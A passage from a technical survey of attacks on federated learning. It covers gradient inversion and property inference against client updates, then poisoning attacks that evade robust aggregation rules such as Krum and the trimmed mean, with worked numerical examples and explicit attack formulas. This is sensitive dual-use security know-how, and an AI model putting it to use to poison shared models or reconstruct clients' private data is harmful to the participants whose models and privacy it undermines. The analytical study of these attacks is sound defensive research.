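| Parameters 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
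| Parameters 1 and 3 | 0.60 | 0.99 | −0.87 |
| Parameters 2 and 3 | 0.60 | 0.99 | −0.87 |

The correlations are the same in both cases because adding 10 to every entry of a column doesn't change its deviations from the mean. The cosines for whole models are all close to 1, so they hardly distinguish one pair from another.

Parameter $m$ has the column $c_m\mathbf{1} + u_m$, where $c_m$ is its value in the last global model, $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones and $u_m$ contains the clients' changes. When the changes are small compared with $c_m$, the cosine between two columns is close to 1 if the two global values have the same sign and close to −1 if they don't. The parameter graph then mostly shows the signs of the global model's parameters, which the attacker already knows from the broadcast. It contains more information early in training, or for parameters near zero, because the changes can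 then be as large as the values.

The client graph has the same weakness. The cosine similarities between the three whole models are 0.995, 0.999 and 0.990. The reversed update (−2, −4, −1), which had a similarity of −1.00 to A's update, produces the model (8, 6, 9), which has a similarity of 0.97 to A's model. A server that compared whole models by cosine would also struggle to tell these two apart.

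Both attacks by Li and colleagues use whole local models, at least in the printed equations. An attacker could easily do better by subtracting the last global model first. Cai and colleagues apply the same formula to updates, which removes the shared global model. But benign updates also have a common component, since all the clients are improving the same model, and Cai and colleagues don't subtract the mean either. This can still matter. In the table, parameters 1 and 3 have a cosine of 0.60 on updates but a correlation of −0.87.

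### Reconstructing training data

An update can also reveal the data it came from. If a client trained a linear classifier on a single image, its update would essentially be that image multiplied by a number, so an eavesdropper could display the update and see the image. Recovering data from real updates is harder because they combine many examples, and in a neural network each example passes through several layers.

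The usual method is gradient inversion. The attacker starts from a guess at the training example, often random noise, and uses the global model to calculate the update this guess would have produced. It compares that with the real update and adjusts the guess to bring the two closer, repeating this thousands of times. Formally, it looks for an input $x$ and label $y$ that solve

$$\min_{x,y}\; d\big(\nabla L(x,y),\, \nabla L(x^*,y^*)\big)$$

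where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the training loss, $(x^*,y^*)$ is the client's real example and $d$ is a distance. Research usually places this attacker at the server. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) adds a compromised client, where the attacker reads the update before encryption. An eavesdropper with a readable upload and the last global model has the same material.

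Early demonstrations of gradient inversion recovered single images from small networks. Later work extended the method to large batches, several rounds of training and text, according to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026).

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, doubt that gradient inversion works on the models people now deploy. They gave the attacker favourable conditions, with one image per update and the correct label already known. Of five modern image classifiers tested at 224 × 224 pixels, only Swin-T yielded a partly recognisable picture. The others produced traces of colour or noise. Three object detectors also resisted the attack when clients trained them in the normal way. Small design choices mattered a great deal. In ResNet18, an older image network,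 moving the normalisation step from after each convolution to before it made the attack work.

These results don't cover attackers who also have a generative model trained on similar data, and Valadi and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be considerably stronger. The results also concern large, modern vision models. Li and colleagues experimented with far simpler models, and many of the models that cheap wireless devices train are probably far simpler too. Large models get much of their protection from their complexity, so the models an eavesdropper is most likely to target may be among the more vulnerable.

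Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The project was not extended after the Swedish privacy authority concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information that another participant could reconstruct. Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that the specific risks are assessed.

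### Inferring properties of the data

An attacker can learn something about an example without reconstructing it. Melis and colleagues tried to infer properties of another participant's data, such as whether a certain person appears in the photos, from updates to a model trained for an unrelated task. Their attacker has its own examples with and without the property. In each round it calculates the updates that each kind would produce from the current global model and trains a classifier to tell them apart. It then applies this classifier to the update it has observed.

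With two participants, subtraction gives the attacker the other's exact update, just as overhearing it would. In one test, the shared model learned to recognise gender, and the attacker identified which batches of photos showed Black people with a perfect AUC of 1.0. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. Text leaks even more directly. A language model's embedding layer stores a list of numbers for each word, and only the numbers for words in the batch change, so the update reveals which words the batch contained.

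The attack weakens when an update covers more data. Melis and colleagues also tested whether the attacker could tell that a particular person's list of visited places was in the training data. With 100 records per batch, 99% of its positive answers were right, but with 2,000 only 62% were. The attack also weakens with more participants. When the attacker saw only the combined update of all the others, its AUC on the photo tasks was around 0.8 with 12 participants and fell further as more joined. Under federated averaging with three and five participants, it detected two faces but missed two others. The attacker also couldn't tell whose data had the property.

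Overhearing individual updates would remove the last problem and the dilution by other clients. Each client's examples would still be blurred together in its update. This blurring is considerable in federated averaging because each upload reflects several passes over the client's whole dataset.

### Leakage as a tool for poisoning

If leaks gave a poisoner a rough copy of the clients' data, it could estimate the global loss that it wants to maximise, which would fill the gap in its optimisation problem. *Learning to Attack Federated Learning*, by Li, Sun and Zheng (2022, not the team behind the graph attacks), describes an untargeted attack of this kind. The attackers estimate the distribution of the clients' combined data by gradient inversion and use it to simulate the whole federated system. They then train an attack policy in the simulation by reinforcement learning (trial and error)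 and apply it to the real system. *A Meta-Reinforcement Learning-Based Poisoning Attack Framework Against Federated Learning* describes a similar attack, in which a generative model infers the data distribution from the global gradient.

Both attacks start from what the server sends to every client, not from overheard updates. The generative attacks that Li and colleagues review in their 2023 paper seem to do the same. In these, a malicious participant trains a generator to imitate the other clients' data. Melis and colleagues object that these generators produce typical members of a class, such as a generic female face, rather than actual training images. This limitation matters much less for poisoning than for privacy, since typical examples may be good enough to estimate a loss.

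Individual updates might give a poisoner a better estimate, particularly when clients' data differ. But the graph attacks don't try to reconstruct data. They use the overheard models only as lists of numbers with certain similarities. This avoids the computation and unreliability of gradient inversion, but leaves the attacker with no data to test whether its model does harm.

Servers can use the leakage as well. In *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2024), the server inverts every client's upload to simulate the data behind it. It adjusts the client's weight after comparing the result with the client's earlier rounds and with the global model. An attacker with no data would have to send a model that, when inverted, still appears to come from a plausible and stable dataset.

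## Simpler attacks with full, partial or no sight of benign updates

An attacker can use overheard updates without a graph. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers published several attacks that need only an average, a spread or a few distances computed from the benign updates, and some later attacks use none of them. Comparing the two groups gives a rough idea of how much overhearing helps an attacker who doesn't use a graph method.

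The earlier five-client example illustrates the formulas. A parameter starts at 1.00, and four benign clients return 1.10, 1.18, 1.22 and 1.30. An attacker controls the fifth client and wants to keep the parameter from reaching the benign average of 1.20.

### A small shift from the average

Early attacks and defences took it for granted that a harmful update has to lie far from the honest ones. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, argued that a small shift in many parameters does the job, because honest values vary anyway. The attacker estimates the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each parameter $j$ across the clients, and every malicious client sends

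$$p_j = \mu_j + z\,\sigma_j$$

The algorithm adds the shift to every parameter, regardless of the direction in which honest training moves it. In the five-client case, honest training raises the parameter, so the attacker has to subtract the shift instead. The four benign values have a standard deviation of 0.072, so with $z=1$ the attacker sends 1.128. Krum selects this value because its score of 0.0035 is lower than the best honest value's 0.0043, and the parameter rises by 0.13 instead of 0.20. Under plain averaging, the same value has almost no effect, giving a new global value of 1.19 instead of 1.20.

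The choice of $z$ depends on how many clients the attacker controls. With $n$ clients, of which $m$ are malicious, the attacker wants its value to be the median, so it needs $s$ honest clients to lie even further out:

$$s = \left\lfloor \tfrac{n}{2}+1 \right\rfloor - m, \qquad z_{\max} = \max\left\{z : \Phi(z) < \tfrac{n-s}{n}\right\}$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution below $z$ standard deviations. For 24 attackers among 50 clients, $s$ is 2, the fraction is 0.96 and $z_{\max}$ is 1.75. Each of the 26 honest clients has a 4% chance of falling beyond that point, so the chance that at least two do is about 28%, although Baruch and colleagues expect enough honest clients there "with high probability". If the formula used the 26 honest clients instead of all 50, $z_{\max}$ would be about 1.43 and the chance about 60%.

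The formula also shows how much the attack depends on the number of attackers. With one attacker among five clients, $z_{\max}$ is 0.25 and the attacker sends 1.18, the same value that one of the benign clients sends.

Baruch and colleagues presented their attack as the first on distributed learning that doesn't need to see everyone's data. If the data is IID and the attacker controls a representative share of the clients, it can let them train honestly and use their results to estimate the mean and spread of the benign updates. Overhearing other clients' updates would only enlarge the sample. The average of $k$ honest values typically misses the true mean by $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.2 standard deviations for 24 values but 0.58 for three. The larger error is serious when the attacker plans to send a value only one standard deviation from the mean. For instance, an attacker who overhears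 only 1.22 and 1.30 gets a mean of 1.26 and a spread of 0.04, and sends a harmless 1.22.

The paper's claim to defeat all existing defences covers only those that existed in 2019. Its main result was that 20% of clients could reduce a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 50%. In 2026 tests by Mouri and colleagues, with the same share of attackers, the attack lowered accuracy by 39 percentage points on CIFAR-10 under plain averaging but by only 5 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

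### Reversing the average

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, started from a gap in what robust aggregation promises. The rules guarantee that the aggregate stays within a certain distance of the true gradient. Training, however, needs the aggregate to point roughly the same way as the true gradient $\nabla F$, which means that their inner product must not be negative:

$$\langle \nabla F,\ \mathrm{Aggr}\rangle \ge 0$$

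Late in training, the true gradient is close to zero, so an aggregate can be very near it and still point the other way. To cause this, each malicious client sends $u = -\epsilon\,\bar v$, where $\bar v$ is the average of the honest clients' updates and $\epsilon$ is a scaling factor.

Under plain averaging with $q$ attackers among $m$ clients, the aggregate is $\frac{m-q-q\epsilon}{m}\,\bar v$, which reverses direction once $\epsilon$ exceeds $(m-q)/q$. For one attacker among five clients, this threshold is 4, the same factor that cancelled the benign clients' progress in the earlier examples.

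Against the median, the attackers send large values. In Xie and colleagues' example, three honest gradients are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, two attackers send −4 and −2, and the median is −0.1, although the honest mean is 0.1. They prove that this works for any parameter whose true gradient is smaller than $\sigma/\sqrt{m-q-1}$ when just under half of the clients are attackers. With 12 attackers among 25 clients, that is 0.29 standard deviations. The attackers need to know only the sign of the honest gradient, because any value below the smallest honest one gives the same median. An ordinary client can usually guess the sign from its own training.

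The attack needs a small $\epsilon$ to defeat Krum. All attackers send the same update, so each has the others as neighbours at distance zero, an advantage that a lone eavesdropper lacks. Xie and colleagues analyse the case where honest clients outnumber attackers by three, so only two honest neighbours add to a malicious update's score. Their proof requires more than $2(\epsilon+2)^2/\epsilon^2+2$ honest clients, which means more than 884 for $\epsilon=0.1$. This condition is sufficient, but Krum already failed with 14 honest clients and 11 attackers in their CIFAR-10 experiment.

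Xie and colleagues let their attackers spy on any server or client, but their formula uses very little of that access. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) expresses both their reversed-average attack and *A Little Is Enough* as $\bar g + \zeta a$, where $\bar g$ is an approximation of the true gradient. For *A Little Is Enough*, $a$ is the negative standard deviation. For the reversed average, $a$ is $-\bar g$, so with $\zeta=1.1$ the attackers send $-0.1\,\bar g$. *A Little Is Enough* therefore needs a mean and a standard deviation, while the reversed average needs only a mean.

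### Attacks fitted to the server's rule

Fang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which rule the server uses. Against Krum, the attacker takes the honest update of a client it controls and moves it in a harmful direction $s$:

$$\phi^{\mathrm{adv}} = \phi^{\mathrm{real}} - \lambda s$$

It then searches for a step size $\lambda$ at which Krum would still select the result, and places its remaining malicious updates close to that result to help it get selected. The search involves simulating Krum, which requires the benign updates or something that resembles them.

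The attack on the trimmed mean is simpler. In Mouri and colleagues' implementation, the attacker computes the mean and standard deviation of each parameter over the clients it controls, then draws a value three to four standard deviations from the mean, in the direction opposite to honest training. In the five-client case, using the benign clients' mean and standard deviation gives a value between 0.91 and 0.98. The trimmed mean is then 1.17, as it would be for any value below 1.10, so more detailed knowledge of the benign updates would not have helped the attacker.

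### The largest shift that stays among the honest updates

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's two attacks from 2021 do not assume a particular rule. Both start from a benign average $\phi^b$ and push it in a fixed direction $\psi$, so that $\phi^{\mathrm{adv}} = \phi^b + \gamma\psi$, and both look for the largest $\gamma$ that a limit on distances allows. Min-Max requires the malicious update to be no further from any benign update than the two most distant benign updates are from each other:

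$$\max_j \|\phi^{\mathrm{adv}}-\phi_j\| \le \max_{k,l}\|\phi_k-\phi_l\|$$

Min-Sum limits the sum of squared distances to the largest sum that any benign update has:

$$\sum_j \|\phi^{\mathrm{adv}}-\phi_j\|^2 \le \max_i \sum_j \|\phi_i-\phi_j\|^2$$

In the five-client case, the two most distant benign values are 0.20 apart. Pushing 1.20 down by $\gamma$ puts the malicious value $0.10+\gamma$ away from 1.30, so $\gamma$ can be at most 0.10 and the attacker sends 1.10. Min-Sum gives the same answer.

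The table shows each attack's effect on this one parameter. With only the four benign clients, plain averaging and the trimmed mean would both give 1.20.

| Attack | Value sent | Plain average | Krum | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Little Is Enough*, $z=1$ | 1.13 | 1.19 | 1.13 | 1.18 |
| Reversed average, $\epsilon=0.1$ | 0.98 | 1.16 | 1.18 or 1.22 | 1.17 |
| Reversed average, $\epsilon=10$ | −1.00 | 0.76 | 1.18 or 1.22 | 1.17 |
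| Fang and colleagues, for the trimmed mean | 0.91 to 0.98 | 1.14 to 1.16 | 1.18 or 1.22 | 1.17 |
| Min-Max and Min-Sum | 1.10 | 1.18 | 1.10 | 1.17 |

The crudest attack works best against plain averaging, while all the attacks have about the same small effect against the trimmed mean. Knowing where the benign values lie helps the attacker only against Krum.

### How much of the benign updates an attacker has to see

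Min-Sum looks as though it needs every benign update. In fact, for $n$ benign updates with average $\bar\phi$,

$$\sum_j \|\phi^{\mathrm{adv}}-\phi_j\|^2 = n\,\|\phi^{\mathrm{adv}}-\bar\phi\|^2 + \sum_j\|\phi_j-\bar\phi\|^2$$

The last term doesn't depend on the attacker, and the same identity holds for each benign update on the other side of the constraint. Min-Sum therefore only requires the malicious update to be no further from the average than the most distant benign update. An attacker who knows the average and that distance doesn't need any other information about the benign updates.

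This makes it possible to estimate what partial sight costs. Suppose the model has many parameters and each benign update lies at about the same distance $r$ from the average, in a direction unrelated to the others. An attacker who averages $k$ of many benign updates misses the true average by about $r/\sqrt{k}$. If it then pushes by $\gamma$, at right angles to that error, its distance from the true average is $\sqrt{\gamma^2 + r^2/k}$. To stay within $r$, it needs

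$$\gamma \le r\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{k}}$$

If the attacker sees every benign update, the limit is $r$. With ten updates it is 0.95$r$, with four 0.87$r$ and with two 0.71$r$. With one update the attacker has no room to deviate, because an honest update is already as far out as the constraint allows. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few updates, and it makes no difference whether the attacker overheard them or got them from clients it controls. The estimate is for IID data, and the error will be larger if clients' data differs.

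### Intercepted uploads under local differential privacy

*On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) compares an attacker who intercepts uploads with one who sees only its own data. It describes experiments with 20 clients whose data is nearly IID. Two of the protocols it tests, LDPSGD and PrivateFL, add noise during local training.

The least informed attacker doesn't even know how many clients there are. It trains on its own data with the sign of the loss reversed, so that each step makes the model worse, and adds noise as the protocol demands. A second attacker knows the number of clients but sees no uploads. It trains one honest model to estimate what the others will send, $\theta_{\mathrm{est}}$, and one bad model to aim for, $\theta_{\mathrm{target}}$. With $n$ of the $N$ clients under its control, each of them sends

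$$\theta_{\mathrm{adv}} = \frac{N\,\theta_{\mathrm{target}} - (N-n)\,\theta_{\mathrm{est}}}{n}$$

A single attacker among five who wants the parameter at zero sends −4.8, as in the first section, if its own training gives an estimate of exactly 1.20. If the estimate is 1.10, it sends −4.4, and the parameter ends at 0.08 instead of zero. Overhearing the benign clients would let the attacker correct this error, but the model is ruined either way.

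In experiments with two attackers among the 20 clients and plain averaging, reversed training raised the error rate of LDPSGD on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, from 22% to 56%. When the attackers knew the number of clients, the error rate rose to 90%. That is no better than random guessing among ten classes, so attackers who intercepted benign updates could hardly have done more damage.

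The intercepting attacker, AdaPA, faces servers with robust aggregation. It reads every benign upload. Against Multi-Krum, a form of Krum that averages several low-scoring updates, it first finds the geometric median $\theta_{\mathrm{geo}}$ of these uploads, the point with the smallest total distance to them. From there it trains with the loss reversed, and after each pass it pulls the result back until

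$$\|\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{geo}}\| \le \min_i\|\theta_i-\theta_{\mathrm{geo}}\|$$

up to a scaling factor. It thus stays about as close to the centre as the most central benign client. Against the trimmed mean, it removes the extreme benign values for each parameter and keeps its own value within the range of those that remain.

On Fashion-MNIST with three attackers and the trimmed mean, reversed training without interception raised the error rate from 22% to 32% under LDPSGD and to 30% under PrivateFL. With AdaPA, the error rate exceeded 50%. Under Multi-Krum, the same attack without interception reached 31% and 23%, respectively, whereas the study reports more than 60% for this share of attackers, apparently with AdaPA.

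These gaps are large, but the attacks differ in more than interception. AdaPA's attacker also knows the server's rule and adapts to it, while the less informed attacker does not. AdaPA's algorithm for these two protocols, as printed, also has no noise step. That matters under the trimmed mean, because an attacker who skipped the noise without intercepting anything also reached 55% on PrivateFL. Under Multi-Krum, skipping the noise did not help, so AdaPA's advantage there must come from seeing the uploads, knowing the rule, or both. Seeing the uploads did not always help. On CIFAR-10 with a larger network and LDP-FL, the protocol that permits only two values per parameter, AdaPA reduced the model's accuracy to 17.3%, while random uploads reduced it to 12.7%.

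### Fake clients that see only the global model

MPAF, an attack from 2022, uses clients that have no data and see no updates. The attacker picks a base model $w'$ that performs badly and has the same structure as the global model $w_t$. In each round, every fake client sends the update

$$g_t = \lambda\,(w' - w_t)$$

With a base value of 0.20, a current value of 1.00 and $\lambda=1$, a fake client sends an update of −0.80, or a local model of 0.20. This is the same malicious value that cancelled the benign clients' progress in the first five-client example. With $\lambda=8$, and honest updates that keep averaging 0.20, the parameter would settle near 0.30. Under plain averaging, the attack is about as damaging as any other. In Mouri and colleagues' tests on MNIST with 20% fake clients, it lowered accuracy from 95% to 10%. But its updates are easy to spot because they have nothing in common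 with honest ones, and under Multi-Krum it lowered accuracy by only 6 points.

PoisonedFL also uses fake clients but keeps its updates pointing in the same direction from round to round. Earlier attacks coordinate their clients within a round but choose a new direction each round, so part of the damage cancels out. If an attacker shifts the model by a distance $a$ in an unrelated direction each round, the total shift after 100 rounds is typically about $10a$, because it grows with the square root of the number of rounds. If the direction stays the same, the total is $100a$. Honest training counteracts both kinds of attack, but a steady push can be small enough in each round to pass the trimmed mean and still build up. On CIFAR-10 under the trimmed mean, PoisonedFL lowered accuracy by 51 points, compared with 8 for MPAF.

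### XFED and the attacker's own honest update

XFED, the attack that Mouri and colleagues propose, runs on real clients that have data but don't communicate with each other. Each attacker does the following in every round:

1. It trains honestly and obtains a benign local model $\phi^b$.
2. For each parameter, it takes the changes in the global model over the last eight rounds and computes their median and their median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance from that median.
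3. It combines these into a single length, $\mu = \|\mathrm{med} + \lambda\,\mathrm{mad}\|$, with $\lambda=4$.
4. It sends $\phi^m = \phi^b - \mu\,\phi^b/\|\phi^b\|$.

Mouri and colleagues describe the last step as pushing the model backwards. But they define $\phi$ as the whole local model, not its difference from the last global model, so the printed formula shrinks the parameters towards zero instead of undoing the round's progress.

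The third step substitutes for the information an eavesdropper would have. Min-Max measures the spread of the benign updates, whereas XFED estimates it from how far the global model moves. This movement doesn't determine the spread, because widely scattered updates can have the same average as closely clustered ones. Mouri and colleagues accept that this movement reflects only the general scale of the benign updates, but argue that this is good enough.

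Their comparison gives *A Little Is Enough*, Min-Max and Fang and colleagues' attack the honest updates of all compromised clients, which make up 20% of the total. None of the attacks sees the other 80%. The figures are percentage points of accuracy lost:

| Attack | Honest updates seen | MNIST, average | MNIST, trimmed mean | MNIST, Multi-Krum | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10, trimmed mean | CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum |
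|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Little Is Enough* | All compromised clients' | 5.0 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 38.9 | 38.6 | 22.4 |
| Min-Max | All compromised clients' | 17.7 | 13.6 | 9.1 | 22.1 | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Fang and colleagues | All compromised clients' (server's rule also known) | 85.2 | 21.3 | 11.9 | 72.2 | 52.4 | 12.6 |
| XFED | The attacker's own | 81.4 | 15.2 | 12.5 | 76.5 | 51.2 | 21.9 |
| MPAF | None | 84.9 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 76.5 | 8.3 | 6.4 |
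| PoisonedFL | None | 83.6 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 62.4 | 50.9 | 3.5 |

Mouri and colleagues concede that Fang and colleagues' attack does more damage than XFED under the trimmed mean, though their paper claims that XFED beats the other attacks by substantial margins in almost all cases. XFED still does about as well as the attacks that pool updates from 10 or 20 clients, and often much better.

That doesn't mean seeing less is an advantage. Min-Max does poorly under plain averaging because it limits its distance from the honest updates, even though plain averaging doesn't check distances. The choice of direction can matter just as much. A second version of XFED, with the same knowledge, pushes every parameter by the same amount instead of in proportion to its size. On MNIST under plain averaging, it lowered accuracy by 29 points, compared with 81 for the main version.

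Some of the published figures also look unreliable. For Fashion-MNIST, the results of Min-Max, *A Little Is Enough* and Fang and colleagues' attack are identical to two decimal places on two quite different networks, whether the server uses plain averaging, the median or Multi-Krum. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to match so closely, so a copying error is likely. Raising XFED's $\lambda$ from 4 to 100 reportedly reduced the damage under plain averaging from 81 points to 10, which is hard to explain because plain averaging doesn't filter any updates.

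### Damage and stealth

Under plain averaging, seeing benign updates adds little damage because attackers who see only the global model already bring accuracy close to guessing, both in Mouri and colleagues' tests and in the local differential privacy study. Under the trimmed mean, an observer also gains little beyond the direction in which honest clients are moving. On CIFAR-10, PoisonedFL, which uses no benign updates, came within two points of Fang and colleagues' attack.

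Krum and its variants are different. Shome and Eiers (2026), in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, tested several of these attacks with nine attackers among 25 clients and IID data. Min-Max and Min-Sum appear to have had the honest updates to work from. Final accuracy under Krum was as follows:

| Dataset | Min-Max | Min-Sum | PoisonedFL |
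|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 17.7% | 10.0% | 57.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10.0% | 10.0% | 84.1% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 2.4% | 2.7% | 72.1% |

Krum stops PoisonedFL, which works without access to honest updates, but fails against the two attacks that measure how far their updates are from honest ones. With the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10, however, PoisonedFL and Min-Sum, one of those two attacks, both reduced accuracy to 10%.

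XFED's results suggest that most of this advantage comes from starting with an honest update, not from seeing other clients' updates. An attacker with its own data can produce an honest update in every round by training honestly. Under Multi-Krum, XFED lowered accuracy by 12.5 points on MNIST and 21.9 on CIFAR-10, while the fake clients of MPAF and PoisonedFL lowered it by between 3 and 7. But in a simulation with 10,000 clients, of which 1% took part in each round, both fake-client attacks lowered accuracy by more than 40 points under Multi-Krum, about the same as XFED and Min-Max.

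An attacker who sees the benign updates can better evade servers that measure distances, because it can keep a malicious update within limits it would otherwise have to guess. Newer defences examine other properties of the updates. Shome and Eiers' method, CRAFT, compresses each update and examines how the compression changes it. Min-Max was the hardest attack for CRAFT to distinguish from honest clients, but in tests on CIFAR-10 with uneven data, CRAFT left the nine attackers with less than 1.3% of the total weight, whereas plain averaging would have given them 36%. Under DnC, a filter that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed along with their attacks, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 59% against Min-Max and 54% against PoisonedFL, so PoisonedFL did slightly more damage without seeing the benign updates. DnC requires a rough estimate of the number of attackers.

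None of these experiments varies only how much the attacker sees of the benign updates. The attacks also differ in direction, strength and knowledge of the aggregation rule, and even the closest comparison, the local differential privacy study, changes at least two things. Still, overhearing should be most useful to an attacker that has no data and faces a server that compares whole updates. Overheard updates would give such an attacker the honest starting point that any client with data already has.

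## Building a malicious model from correlations among overheard updates

Unlike the simpler attacks, the graph attacks use cosine similarities calculated from the overheard updates. Li and colleagues released the attack on the client graph as a preprint in 2023 and published it in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in 2024. They released the attack on the parameter graph as a preprint in 2024 and published it in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* in January 2025.

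In both attacks, the attacker splits the overheard models into a graph of similarities and the "data features" left after removing the graph. It alters the graph, recombines it with the original features and uploads one of the resulting models. Li and colleagues expect the original features to make the upload look genuine and the altered graph to make it harmful.

### Altering the client graph

The attacker puts the $J$ local models it has overheard into a table $X$, with one row per client and one column per parameter. It then calculates the cosine similarity of every pair of rows, which gives a $J \times J$ matrix $K$, the client graph.

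A graph autoencoder then compresses this graph and rebuilds it. Its first half, the encoder, turns each client's row into a short list of numbers, called a code. Li and colleagues use a graph convolutional network with two layers, each of which computes

$$Z_{\text{new}} = \phi\big(D^{-1/2}(K+I)\,D^{-1/2}\,Z\,\Theta\big)$$

Here $Z$ has one row per client and presumably starts as $X$. The identity matrix $I$ strengthens each client's link to itself, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix containing the row sums of $K+I$. The network learns the weights $\Theta$, and $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. Each layer replaces a client's row with a weighted average of all clients' rows, giving similar clients more weight, and then transforms the result.

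This averaging removes much of what distinguishes the clients. If five clients all have similarities close to 1, each client's new row is about one third its own old row and two thirds the other four clients' rows. The differences between clients shrink to about a sixth of their size in each layer, or a thirty-sixth after two layers, unless the learned weights enlarge them again.

The second half of the autoencoder, the decoder, rebuilds the graph from the codes:

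$$\hat K = \sigma(ZZ^\top), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The decoder takes the dot product of each pair of clients' codes and uses the sigmoid function $\sigma$ to map it to the range from 0 to 1. Two clients with long codes that point the same way get an edge close to 1. Ordinary training would make $\hat K$ match $K$ as closely as possible. In the 2023 attack, the attacker also trains the model to raise the global loss, so $\hat K$ should resemble the real graph but differ from it in a harmful way.

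### Putting the models back together

The attacker next calculates the Laplacian matrix of each graph:

$$L = \mathrm{diag}(K\mathbf 1) - K$$

$K\mathbf 1$ is the list of row sums, which the formula places on the diagonal. Cai and colleagues wrote out the row sums in this way in 2025. The 2023 and 2024 papers print $\mathrm{diag}(K)$, which would normally mean the diagonal of $K$ itself, but row sums are the standard definition. For any list $x$ with one value per client,

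$$x^\top L x = \sum_{i<j} K_{ij}\,(x_i - x_j)^2$$

which is small if similar clients have similar values. The eigenvectors of $L$ form the graph Fourier basis. They split any such list into patterns, much as ordinary Fourier analysis splits a sound into slow and fast vibrations. One pattern is constant, with the same value for every client and an eigenvalue of zero. The others contrast some clients with the rest.

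Let $U$ contain the eigenvectors for the real graph as its columns, and $\hat U$ those for the rebuilt graph. The attacker calculates

$$S = U^{-1}X, \qquad \hat X = \hat U S$$

and uploads one row of $\hat X$ as its local model. It then updates a number $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, which determines how heavily the next round's training penalises distance from the global model.

$S$ contains the same information as $X$, because multiplying $S$ by $U$ gives $X$ back, although Li and colleagues describe $S$ as the data features of the models without the correlations among them. The attack changes the models only to the extent that $\hat U$ differs from $U$.

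### What the attacker sends in the client-graph attack

The two bases are orthogonal, meaning that their columns have length one and are at right angles to each other. The inverse of $U$ is therefore its transpose, and the two steps combine into one:

$$\hat X = \hat U U^\top X = QX$$

$Q$ is also orthogonal, so each of its rows has length one. If the attacker uploads the row with coefficients $q_1, \dots, q_J$, it sends

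$$w^a = \sum_j q_j w_j, \qquad \sum_j q_j^2 = 1$$

The malicious model is a weighted sum of the overheard models. The neural network, the Laplacians and the Fourier bases only determine the $J$ coefficients of that sum. If two parameters have the same ratio in every overheard model, they therefore have that ratio in the malicious model too.

If the similarities are positive, the constant pattern belongs to both bases, so the coefficients must add up to 1 or −1. Their squares must also add up to 1, so if no coefficient is negative, one is 1 and the others are 0, and the attacker sends a copy of an overheard model. To send anything else, it has to subtract at least one client's model. With two overheard clients, it can send only one of the two models or its negative.

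The constraint on the squares explains how the upload could pass for an honest one. Suppose each benign model is $w_j = c + e_j$, where $c$ is common to all clients and the deviations $e_j$ have the same length $r$ and are at right angles to each other. With coefficients that add up to 1, the attacker sends

$$w^a = c + \sum_j q_j e_j$$

and the length of its deviation is $r\sqrt{\sum_j q_j^2} = r$. The malicious model is exactly as far from the common part as an honest one, whatever the autoencoder has learned. But it also contains $c$ in full, including all the progress on which the benign clients agree. The attacker can choose only how to deviate, and only among the directions in which the overheard clients already differ. If the coefficients add up to −1, the attacker sends $-c$ instead, which opposes the honest clients but is much easier to detect.

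This limit is looser if $\mathrm{diag}(K)$ is read literally. The constant pattern is then generally no longer an eigenvector, and the coefficients can add up to anything between $-\sqrt J$ and $\sqrt J$. For example, a sum of 0.5 would halve the common part.

### Three clients and four possible uploads

The earlier three-client example shows how little the graph itself determines. Clients A, B and C sent the updates (2, 4, 1), (1, 2, 2) and (2, 4, 0). The similarities are 0.87 between A and B, 0.98 between A and C, and 0.75 between B and C. Besides the constant pattern, the real graph has one basis vector that mainly contrasts A with C and another that mainly contrasts B with C.

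Suppose the autoencoder rebuilds the graph with similarities of 0.80, 0.80 and 0.90, and the attacker uploads the row that corresponds to client A. An eigenvector remains an eigenvector if all its signs are reversed, and the equations don't specify which version to use. For this row, two of the three choices matter, so the same two graphs give four different uploads:

| Basis vectors of the rebuilt graph | Coefficients of A, B and C | Malicious update |
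|---|---|---|
| Neither reversed | 0.18, 0.97, −0.15 | (1.03, 2.06, 2.12) |
| One contrast reversed | 0.49, −0.31, 0.82 | (2.30, 4.61, −0.12) |
| Constant pattern reversed | −0.49, 0.31, −0.82 | (−2.30, −4.61, 0.12) |
| Both reversed | −0.18, −0.97, 0.15 | (−1.03, −2.06, −2.12) |

In every case, the squares of the coefficients add up to 1 and parameter 2 changes by twice as much as parameter 1. With neither vector reversed, the malicious update is almost a copy of B's. Averaging it with the three honest updates gives (1.51, 3.02, 1.28), close to the honest average of (1.67, 3.33, 1.00). With the constant pattern reversed, the average is (0.67, 1.35, 0.78), so the attacker slows training considerably. The result depends on the directions of the vectors, which the numerical software sets arbitrarily.

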